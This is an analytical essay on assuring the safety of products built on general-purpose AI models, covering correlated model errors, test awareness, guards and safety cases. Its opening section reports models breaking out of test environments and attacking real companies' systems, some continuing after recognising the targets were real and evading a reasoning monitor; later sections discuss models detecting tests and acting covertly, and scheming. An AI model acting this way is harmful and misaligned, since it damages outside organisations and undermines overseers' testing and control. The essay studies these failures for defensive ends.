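Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

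The review had missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August while preparing records for METR, which is investigating the case. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised it for leaving the earliest incident then known undetected for about three months, and saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The fourth incident went undetected for about seven months.

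At first Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, arguing that its models had attacked real systems because they had been led to treat them as part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew this explanation as too strong. When it re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack even as it became clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the signs were unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had concluded in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but treated it as a legitimate part of the exercise. A third model had stopped once it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran that incident.

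The false assumption about the internet connection was therefore only part of the cause. Anthropic now also blames what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, since an isolated model has no outside system to attack. The Therac-25 accidents likewise required both a faulty component and a missing barrier.

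Anthropic has since written the conditions down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices that it asks of every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- By default, the environment has no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation begins.
- The tester has the model itself look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision.
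- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot solve it is more likely to look elsewhere.
- The instructions state which systems are in scope, and give limits as instructions rather than as facts about the environment.
- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model goes beyond the scope.

The first alone would have prevented these incidents. It resembles an assumption of use with a quick check attached. Either company could have done the check but neither did, as in Leveson's warning about shared tasks.

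The fourth practice is to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet." The first sentence is a claim about the environment, one of Michael Jackson's domain assumptions K, and it gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. The second is a requirement on the machine and belongs to S. It applies even if somebody has left a connection open. The model may still disobey it, so Anthropic also asks for isolation.

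Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that watch a run live and can block actions caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This is a new form of common-cause failure, in which the same false statement misleads both the component and the check on it.

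These results do not apply directly to ordinary products. The models ran without the classifiers that Anthropic adds to models on general sale, and the company found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. The exercises also instructed the models to attack something. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

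## Where the comparison between a reused component and a general-purpose model holds and breaks

In the failures just described, people made false assumptions about the users, the timing, the version or the test network, much as engineers had with rockets and radiotherapy machines. Comparing a general-purpose model to a reused component works well for questions about who knows what and how far a fault can spread. It works less well for testing, because a model has no full specification, behaves differently with different instructions, and can sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

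### What neither side can see

A model's developer knows little about the products its customers build, and the customers cannot look inside the model. Feakins and colleagues point out that carmakers used to be able to follow a machine-learning component from data collection to final testing. A carmaker that buys access to a language model can't do this and has few ways to change a particular behaviour.

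On Ariane 5 the missing knowledge at least existed, divided between the partners. With a model, some of it does not exist anywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system should achieve there.
3. Look for the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
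6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify it against the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Put the evidence together in a safety case.

The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly do the first five steps because it does not know the environment, so the integrator has to do them. Steps 6 and 7 are hard for everyone because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its answers.

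Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that no accident to a modern aircraft came from a failure at step 7, and that investigators traced all of them to step 5. They give no count, but the 737 MAX fits their claim because its software did what Boeing had specified. If they are right, a general-purpose model adds a weakness at step 7, where aviation has been strong, and does not fix the existing weakness at step 5.

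Past success also encourages people to trust the system in both cases. A company that has used a model for a year to answer customers' e-mails may feel safe using it to assess insurance claims, but its clean record is evidence only about e-mails. The model's fluent writing makes this mistake easier, because its answers look equally competent on both tasks.

### One fault in many products

Every copy of a model has the same faults, so a rare fault can affect many people. If a fault shows up in one conversation in 100,000, and 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it affects 5,000 people a week. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when companies replicate them on a vast scale.

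A backup model from another company may repeat the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33 and 13 per cent.

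Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An integrator who picks the two best models may therefore get a pair that shares more errors than two mediocre models would.

Mistakes in the tests account for some of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong, and concluded that some of these "errors" came from mistakes in the test. But those 160 are little more than 1 per cent of the questions, so flawed questions probably explain only a small part of what Kim and colleagues found.

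*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they estimated the probability of 568 events. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training. Any two forecasters also tend to have large errors when something unlikely happens, so part of this correlation would appear between good human forecasters too.

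In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to find models that fail separately. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions and estimated how many patterns each pair of models shared by measuring how much a compression program gained from compressing their answers together. They then gave the models ten unrelated tests and measured how much their errors agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, which is 48 per cent lower but still above chance. Comparing the meaning of the answers instead did not help (0.141 against 0.139). They did not test whether combining dissimilar models makes a product more reliable.

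Other researchers have tested combinations on programming tasks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, again using a million random inputs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a vote among three programs failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a broader experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, with 12 models and 224 problems, in which a vote among five models gave less than half of the improvement that independence would have allowed. Voting is still worthwhile, but a safety case can't rest on multiplying the individual failure rates.

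Models are also poor at checking similar models. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each marker overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. McDermid and colleagues had raised the same concern about proposals to use one AI system to confirm that another is safe, because they expect two models with the same training data to have similar limitations.

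Shared errors affect the public as well as integrators. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing a quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this increase is harmless, since 20 perfect recruiters would also agree on who is unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has closer to one chance than twenty. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) is motivated by this concern.

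### Upstream and downstream assurance

McDermid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety work on AI. *Upstream* assurance focuses on the model itself, mostly through capability tests and the developer's safeguards. *Downstream* assurance focuses on a product in the setting where people will use it, as engineers have long done with aircraft and medical devices.

They use a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, it touches frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers must limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be to switch off its autonomy before they start work and switch it back on only from a safe distance.

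The setting also determines how to interpret test results. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, whereas prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards can succeed in tens of per cent of trials. McDermid and colleagues point out that even a success rate that high could be acceptable or disastrous, depending on what the product does.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. Aviation regulation therefore already applies the principle Leveson drew from the Therac-25 accidents, that safety is a property of the whole system.

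The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a similar principle to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their example is a phishing e-mail, which tricks people into opening a harmful link. The e-mail itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write any phishing e-mail would have to refuse to write e-mails at all. They conclude that defences should mainly be placed outside the model, for instance in e-mail filters.

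Selbst and colleagues, who write about fairness in algorithms, describe a related mistake, the *portability trap*, in which someone takes a tool designed for one social setting and assumes it will work as well in another. Phishing and the portability trap have different implications for the argument, because a phisher deliberately misuses a model that works, while a well-meaning integrator uses a model that doesn't suit her setting. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to other failures. They think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on wrong legal or medical answers.

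Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This seems right for accidents. A model with fewer errors makes most products safer, just as corrected code would have made the Therac-25 safer, but nobody can judge a product's safety from the model's error rate alone.

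### No specification and no list of inputs

Someone on the Ariane project could have compared the unit's limit of 32,767 with the value of BH on the new trajectory. For most of what a language model does, there are no such numbers to compare. In Michael Jackson's terms, nobody has a specification S for a model's whole behaviour, so an integrator can't deduce that the requirement R will be met, even if she is sure of her domain assumptions K.

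Older programs, like models, have too many possible inputs to test them all, since two 64-bit numbers already allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations. But an engineer can sort an older program's inputs into classes that the program treats alike, such as values of BH above and below the limit, and test a few from each. This is harder with a model, because a small change in wording can change the answer. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people described a brain bleed in very similar words and received opposite advice.

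Repairing faults one at a time does not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think that such models have huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. Suppose a model has 10,000, and each affects one request in a million. Together they affect

10,000 × 0.000001 = 1 per cent

of requests, and a developer who finds and repairs 100 of them brings this down only to 0.99 per cent.

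One reply is that real specifications were never complete. The inertial unit's specification, for example, did not include the limit on BH. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* adds that a metal rod in a car is just as strong whether or not a safety standard for rods exists, but grants that using the rod without a standard would be unwise. The second point matters more to an integrator, because she has to decide whether to use the rod before she knows how it will perform.

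A better reply is that she may not need a specification of the model. Suppose that a company lets a model approve payments, and a short conventional program blocks any payment that does not match an order in both amount and recipient. If G is the specification of this program, the engineer can try to show that

G, K ⊢ R

without assuming anything about the model. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend external checks of this kind, but they do not fit every task. A payment is easy to compare with an order, while a research summary or a letter to a bereaved customer has no obvious right answer. If another model does the checking, the problem of shared errors comes back.

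### Instructions, tools and new versions

The Ariane project moved the inertial unit to a new rocket practically unchanged, whereas an integrator changes a model while installing it, by writing standing instructions, giving it documents to draw on and connecting it to tools such as a calendar or a payment system. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons of such systems should cover the whole configuration, including the memory and the history of earlier exchanges.

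Some integrators also *fine-tune* a model, training it further on their own examples. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on data that looked harmless could change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The developer's test results may then no longer apply to the model that the customer uses.

New versions of a model raise a similar difficulty. Engineers who change a conventional program can see which lines changed and repeat the tests that those lines affect, as aviation's rules for reused software require. Training changes numbers throughout a model, and nobody can list beforehand which answers will change. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

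Test evidence therefore goes out of date quickly. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a product fails on fewer than one request in 100,000, an integrator needs about 300,000 test requests without a failure. If she moves to a new version every ten weeks and repeats the test for each one, she has to run nearly 4,300 requests a day, and somebody has to judge every answer.

She can still fix her own configuration by using a dated version of the model, keeping the instructions and list of tools the same, and testing that combination. Standards for industrial equipment have long allowed this for configurable parts. Running a model is also far cheaper than flying a rocket. For a modest target of one failure in 1,000 requests, 3,000 answers without a failure are enough, and one person spending a minute on each could check them in 50 hours. For much stricter targets, she would need a program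 to mark the answers, and if that program is a similar model, it will overlook some of the same errors.

Even if the model's configuration stays fixed, the old hazard analysis may not remain valid when a developer extends the system. An assistant that drafts e-mails and one that can also send them may make mistakes equally often, but the second can send a mistake to a customer before anyone has read it. Similarly, when Boeing extended MCAS, it kept the same assumption about how pilots would respond, although a late response had become much more dangerous.

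### Dangers that depend little on the product

In the older accidents, a component caused harm because it did the wrong thing in its setting, whereas a model that helps someone make a biological weapon does exactly what its user wants. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in their paper on systems engineering that such harms may come from a system's capabilities rather than from any failure.

Downstream assurance is weak against deliberate misuse because the user does not benefit from a careful product and can choose among all the products that contain the model. If 999 out of 1,000 integrators install perfect filters, he can use the remaining one's product. Protection that the developer applies for every customer does not have this gap. McDermid and colleagues compare weapons and cyberattacks to what aviation engineers call *particular risks*, events whose effects spread far beyond the part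 that failed. Their example is an engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that controls inside the model can do much even here. They argue that information about pathogens is readily available, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They say most of the questions a terrorist would ask are general questions about biology, so the only way to guarantee that a model doesn't help is for it to refuse all bioengineering questions. They would use *red teaming*, in which testers try to misuse a model, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce in any context.

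Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to perfect refusal still looks sound, but their judgment of how much help a model can give dates from early 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Their choice between model and product is also too narrow. A developer can screen requests with separate programs, as Anthropic does with its classifiers, and can monitor an account over hundreds of requests, which they themselves consider far easier than building safety into the model. These defences cover every product that reaches the model through the developer's servers, but not products whose makers run their own copy of a model with published parameters.

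Bloomfield and Rushby criticize upstream work for a different reason. They say governments and developers concentrate on hostile users and catastrophic outcomes, without explaining how they selected those cases, and neglect ordinary uses. Ordinary uses matter more to most integrators, but a claim that a model gives little help with weapons is still useful to all of them, because none could establish it alone.

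### Models that can tell a test from real use

Unlike a valve, a model may respond to signs that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models recognise such signs. The models read 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a real need or assessed the model.

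The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may well score higher.

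These figures are less exact than they look. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so a different mix of records can reorder the models. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble what developers see.

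More importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly. Their result is therefore close to an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted, and does not show whether a model acts on the recognition. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research altered models' written reasoning. Models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such thoughts. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects of this kind on the answers of reasoning models with published parameters, and Abdelnabi and Salem, who found effects that differed between models in size and direction.

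If models do act on it, more testing does not help. Suppose that a model behaves dangerously in 1 per cent of real cases of some kind, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 per cent = 0.2 per cent,

and a million further tests of the same sort would only confirm this figure, which is five times too low.

Tests have always differed from use. Boeing's simulator pilots, for example, did not face a failed vane. The usual remedy is to make the test more like the real thing, and it also applies to models, since an integrator can draw test requests from her own product's records. It is harder to apply to models, though, because nobody knows all the signs that a model responds to, whereas engineers can list the physical differences between a bench and a rocket and remove the ones that matter. Researchers at OpenAI proposed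 taking real conversations and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues tried this with up to nine rewritten messages, and the original writer's influence persisted.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, which is partly why Claude models attacked real companies in 2026. An integrator whose product runs in unusual surroundings, such as a newly installed system full of placeholder data, should consider that the model may treat real work as an exercise.

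### Models that notice something is wrong

The inertial unit on Ariane 5 could not detect that it was on a different rocket, but a general-purpose model sometimes responds sensibly to a situation that nobody planned for. If a customer of an invoicing service mentions in passing that she wants to kill herself, a good model will respond to that and not just process the invoice. This difference favours AI more than any other, because many accidents began with a condition that no designer had listed.

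*Safety-II* is an approach in safety research that explains safe operation by people's ability to adapt to events nobody predicted. McDermid and colleagues suggest exploring what it could teach about general-purpose models. If a model has some of that ability, a product that uses it may be safer in unforeseen conditions than its list of tested uses implies.

A model's judgment may be wrong or inconsistent. In the laptop test by Feakins and colleagues, one model refused a spoken command to stop. One of Anthropic's models stopped partway through a real attack, but usually continued when the company re-ran the incident. Models also lack facts that anyone would need to judge well. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that can't tell whether a question is somebody's homework.

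An integrator who relies on the model to notice an unusual situation is making the kind of assumption Boeing made about pilots. It may be true most of the time, but she should not rely on it in a safety case until she has tested the model on such situations.

### Which lessons survive

| Difference | Lesson that loses force | Lesson that survives |
|---|---|---|
| No full specification | Compare the component's limits with the new use (Ariane 5) | Keep a barrier that works whatever the component does (Therac-25) |
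| Instructions, tools and versions vary | Repeat only the tests that a change affects (aviation's reuse rules) | Redo the hazard analysis when the component gains more control (737 MAX) |
| Some dangers depend little on the product | Let whoever knows the setting take care of safety (Therac-25) | Do not depend on a single safeguard (Therac-25) |
| A model may recognise a test | Trust a test with realistic inputs (Ariane 5) | Keep checking assumptions in service (TCAS) |
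| A model may notice an unusual situation | Treat every unlisted condition as unprotected (Ariane 5) | Measure how often someone notices before relying on it (737 MAX) |

The lesson from Ariane 5 carries over least well to general-purpose models, because it requires a limit that somebody can write down. It still applies to the few limits developers know, such as the maximum length of an input. The lesson about barriers carries over best, since a program that blocks a mismatched payment works whichever version of the model is running and whether or not the model treats the request as a test. But a barrier cannot protect anyone from a user who wants the harmful result and builds a product without one.

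## Ways to argue safety for one model in many products

A company that builds a general-purpose model into a product has to argue that the product is safe, but the developer holds most of the evidence about the model. There are four main ways to divide the work:

- The company writes a complete safety case for each product.
- The developer writes one part for all products and attaches conditions to it.
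- The developer argues that the model would be harmless even in the worst use.
- The company designs the product so that its safety hardly depends on the model.

All four are still mostly proposals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that only a few developers have begun to use safety cases, and only for particular risks.

### A complete case for each product

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for the whole case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The team behind a product makes up to four linked arguments:

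1. In the ethics argument, the team shows that the people affected share the benefits and the remaining risks fairly.
2. In the system argument, it describes the setting where the product will operate, lists the hazards there and derives safety requirements from them. It also has to show that the product stays safe enough outside that setting.
3. If a model has one specific purpose, the team justifies its training data and tests it against those requirements.
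4. If the model is general-purpose, the team argues about its dangerous abilities and its safeguards.

In intensive care, standard procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they give a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start the infusion before the prescription is written. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would rest on a false boundary assumption and could delay urgent treatment.

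The other example is a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The model recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, while doctors had made them in 3 per cent. The researchers retrained it with a penalty for sudden changes, and the rate fell to 8 per cent. A company that buys access to a general-purpose model usually can't retrain it this way, so it would have to limit the doses with a separate program.

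A complete safety case for each product assumes that the team has described the setting correctly and that the product still contains the model they tested. The drawback is the amount of work. A company with 20 products has to review about 100 cases a year if its supplier releases a new model every ten weeks. Other companies repeat the same work on the same model, and all of them have less information about it than the developer.

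Habli and colleagues say that the field urgently needs case studies of actual AI systems. They also acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that a case risks becoming a paperwork exercise. An official review concluded that this had happened with the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

### A shared module with conditions

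The developer could instead make one argument about how the model behaves and state the conditions under which it holds. Each company that uses the model would then show that its product meets those conditions. Car makers already work this way with "safety elements out of context", which are components developed without a specific vehicle in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby, who leave the hazard analysis to the companies building applications, suggest asking which general claims about a model would help these companies most.

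According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a safety case should state what lies inside the system boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. It should also record how the system may change while its safety claim is in force.

Suppose that a company sells hospitals a triage assistant built on a general-purpose model. A nurse enters an emergency patient's symptoms and measurements, the assistant suggests one of five levels of urgency, and the nurse decides. The developer's module contains this claim: "Version 1 rates at most one in 50 urgent patients too low." It has three conditions:

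| Condition | Who checks it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Every record describes an adult and includes the main complaint, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level | The company | A program rejects incomplete records and records of children |
| A nurse reviews every suggestion and catches at least four out of five that are too low | The hospital | Each month it gives nurses simulated patients with some wrong suggestions |
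| Version 1 produces every answer within 10 seconds; otherwise the nurse rates the patient unaided | The company | A program logs the version and the delay, and discards answers that don't comply |

If all three hold, the proportion of urgent patients who leave triage with too low a rating is at most

0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004,

or one in 250. The company uses this figure in the safety case for the assistant.

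Now the developer releases version 2 and announces that it will withdraw version 1.

1. The program that enforces the third condition keeps version 2 out of the product, because the module makes no claim about it.
2. The developer tests version 2 and issues a new module. Version 2 makes half as many errors, one in 100, but may take 20 seconds to answer. Backing the new figure with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 urgent test cases without an error, or more if there are any.
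3. The company finds that its 10-second limit would discard many answers. It has to ask the hospitals whether they prefer a longer wait or more unaided ratings.
4. The hospital tests its nurses again. They have noticed that the assistant is rarely wrong and have begun to trust it, so they now catch only half of the ratings that are too low. The rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200, which is worse than before.
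5. The hospital stays on version 1 and changes the procedure, for example by having nurses rate each patient before they see the suggestion. If this fails, it has to go back to unaided triage when the developer withdraws version 1.

A better model has made the product less safe. No test of the model alone would have shown this, so the company would have approved the update if it had checked only the software.

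A shared module covers only the conditions its authors thought of. The multiplication is also valid only if the nurses' figure comes from the kinds of mistakes the assistant really makes. If the simulated errors are obvious, but the real ones involve heart attacks with unusual symptoms that nurses also miss, the true rate is higher than the calculated one. A developer can make a claim about triage only if it has tested triage.

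### Who is responsible when the purpose changes

The conditions also define when a hospital has gone beyond the tested use. If it starts using the assistant to rate children, the developer's claim no longer applies. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, determines who is then legally responsible.

The Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its *provider*, the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Triage of emergency patients is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company that sells the assistant is its provider from the start. Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

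- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Using the adult assistant for children would probably count as a substantial modification if the company had ruled out that use. The third rule would apply to a hospital that licensed a general chatbot for drafting letters and then had it rank emergency patients.

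The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital then has all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

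A company that builds a high-risk system must also make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components that sets out the information and technical access they will provide. The agreement would be a good place to state a module's conditions. These duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

### An argument from the worst use

Nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand a set of worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, because a plant that survives those will also survive smaller events. A model developer can make a similar argument by choosing the catastrophes it wants to rule out and working out which abilities a model would need to cause them. Its testers then try to draw out those abilities under conditions that favour an attacker. If a catastrophe requires a certain ability in every setting, and the model lacks it, no product that contains the model can cause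 that catastrophe.

Habli and colleagues summarise a framework that Joshua Clymer and colleagues built around such arguments in 2024. While a model is weak, the developer can argue that it cannot cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer must argue that controls contain it or that it behaves in a trustworthy way, or cite the judgment of a credible AI adviser. Controls work differently in different settings, so as models improve, the argument loses its main advantage of applying across products.

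An argument from inability assumes almost nothing about the product, but it does assume that the testers found everything the model can do, that nobody will add the missing ability later with more training or better tools, and that the list of catastrophes is complete. Nuclear engineers can consider earthquakes, floods and impacts one by one, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can draw up a list for AI that covers enough.

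*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one such argument. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was unable to *scheme*, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias. They objected that the tests recorded behaviour in specific tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked an internal ability. They also found no adequate description of where people would use the model or how it would be overseen there. They applied the standards for a deployment decision rather than for research, and did not claim that the model could scheme.

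Even a sound argument of this kind would do little to show that the triage company's product is safe, because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon can still underestimate the urgency of a heart attack.

### The dispute over context

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that frontier developers and their research allies have proposed, and say that work on a safety case always begins by scoping the system and its context.

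Their main complaint, though, is that frontier safety cases come after the developer has finished the model, and justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. In aviation, they say, engineers make a system safe through their decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of a safety case that runs from the first design until the system is retired.

They also point out that frontier researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in other industries. That justification fails if developers don't adopt those industries' methods.

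The complaint about timing is convincing, but the one about context is only partly convincing. Clymer and colleagues do define a safety case in terms of "a particular setting", but that link to a setting is weaker in practice, because developers use arguments from inability to avoid describing every setting. The top claim in the example by Feakins and colleagues, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", doesn't specify a setting either. The main difference is that their example draws evidence from development, deployment and the time after release.

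Habli had taken a more conciliatory position a year earlier. He and his colleagues wrote in the BIG paper that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context, and that developers should show with high confidence that their models lack them. In their view, the risk assessment should follow once somebody has defined the context. This division of responsibility seems right, because a company selling a triage tool can't rule out scheming, and the model's developer has no way to know how a hospital reviews the tool's suggestions.

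Developers do not seem to have replied to the paper directly, but others have since taken positions on the same question. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, explains that engineers who draw the boundary too tightly miss risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too widely have to deal with risks they cannot control. He thinks it is unclear how to apply such methods to highly capable AI, because doing so immediately raises unsolved scientific problems in *agent foundations*, the study of the theory of goal-directed systems.

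*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries and stable designs, which modern AI systems lack. It proposes new templates for claims, arguments and evidence rather than abandoning the method.

OpenAI has moved closer to the critics' position on timing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, and described full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This covers more of a model's life, but it doesn't restore the link to a particular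 use, because public release includes every product that customers might build.

### Simple parts that carry the safety claim

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the model as little as possible. Engineers have long used bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical systems in a similar way. The steps are:

1. Analyse the hazards of the particular product.
2. Find a condition that keeps the product out of danger and is easier to check than the model's whole answer.
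3. Write a small conventional program, a *guard*, that enforces the condition from outside the model.
4. Add further layers, such as human review, in case the guard fails.

On a drone, for example, a guard can limit the commands that an AI component sends to the propellers, so a strange output cannot cause a violent turn.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that better models will still need guards, because a model has too many rare faults for developers to repair them all. In an example they borrow from Philip Koopman, a system has 100,000 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, its developer has seen only about 1 per cent of them.

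The triage company could add a guard that gives any unconscious patient, or any patient with very low oxygen, the highest urgency whatever the model suggests. Suppose this rule recognises 70 per cent of urgent patients. If the model's errors were spread evenly, only those among the other 30 per cent would matter, and the rate would fall from 0.004 to

0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012,

or about one in 830. But the rule recognises the obvious cases, which the model probably rates correctly anyway. If all the model's errors are among the other 30 per cent, the rate stays at one in 250, although the company is now protected if a future version starts to make obvious mistakes.

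A guard therefore assumes that its measurements are correct and that its rule covers the dangerous cases. The design's weak point is that developers can't supply one guard for all products. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a guard on a model asked to rewrite a text can't tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving an essay or a student committing plagiarism. Each company has to build its own guards, and some hazards, like an unusual heart attack, have no simple test. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide programming interfaces where customers can attach guards, and they don't count on safeguards inside the model because those rely on the model's understanding of the situation, including any mistakes in it.

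The designs differ in how much work a new model version causes:

| Design | What must stay true | Work after a new model version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete case for each product | The setting matches its description, and the model is the one tested | Every company reviews every case |
| Shared module | Products meet every condition, and no important condition is missing | The developer issues a new module, and companies and their customers recheck the conditions |
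| Worst-case argument | Tests drew out the model's full abilities | The developer repeats the tests |
| Guards outside the model | Measurements are correct and the rules cover the hazards | Companies check that the new version can't act without passing the guard |

A careful triage company would combine them. It could use a guard for the obvious emergencies and a module for the rest, and rely on the developer's worst-case argument for weapons and cyberattacks.

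### Cases that update themselves

A supplier may update its model without telling customers, so Lee and colleagues draw on Cârlan and colleagues' proposal for *dynamic safety cases*. In these, software links the claims in a case to live measurements and helps people revise the case when something changes.

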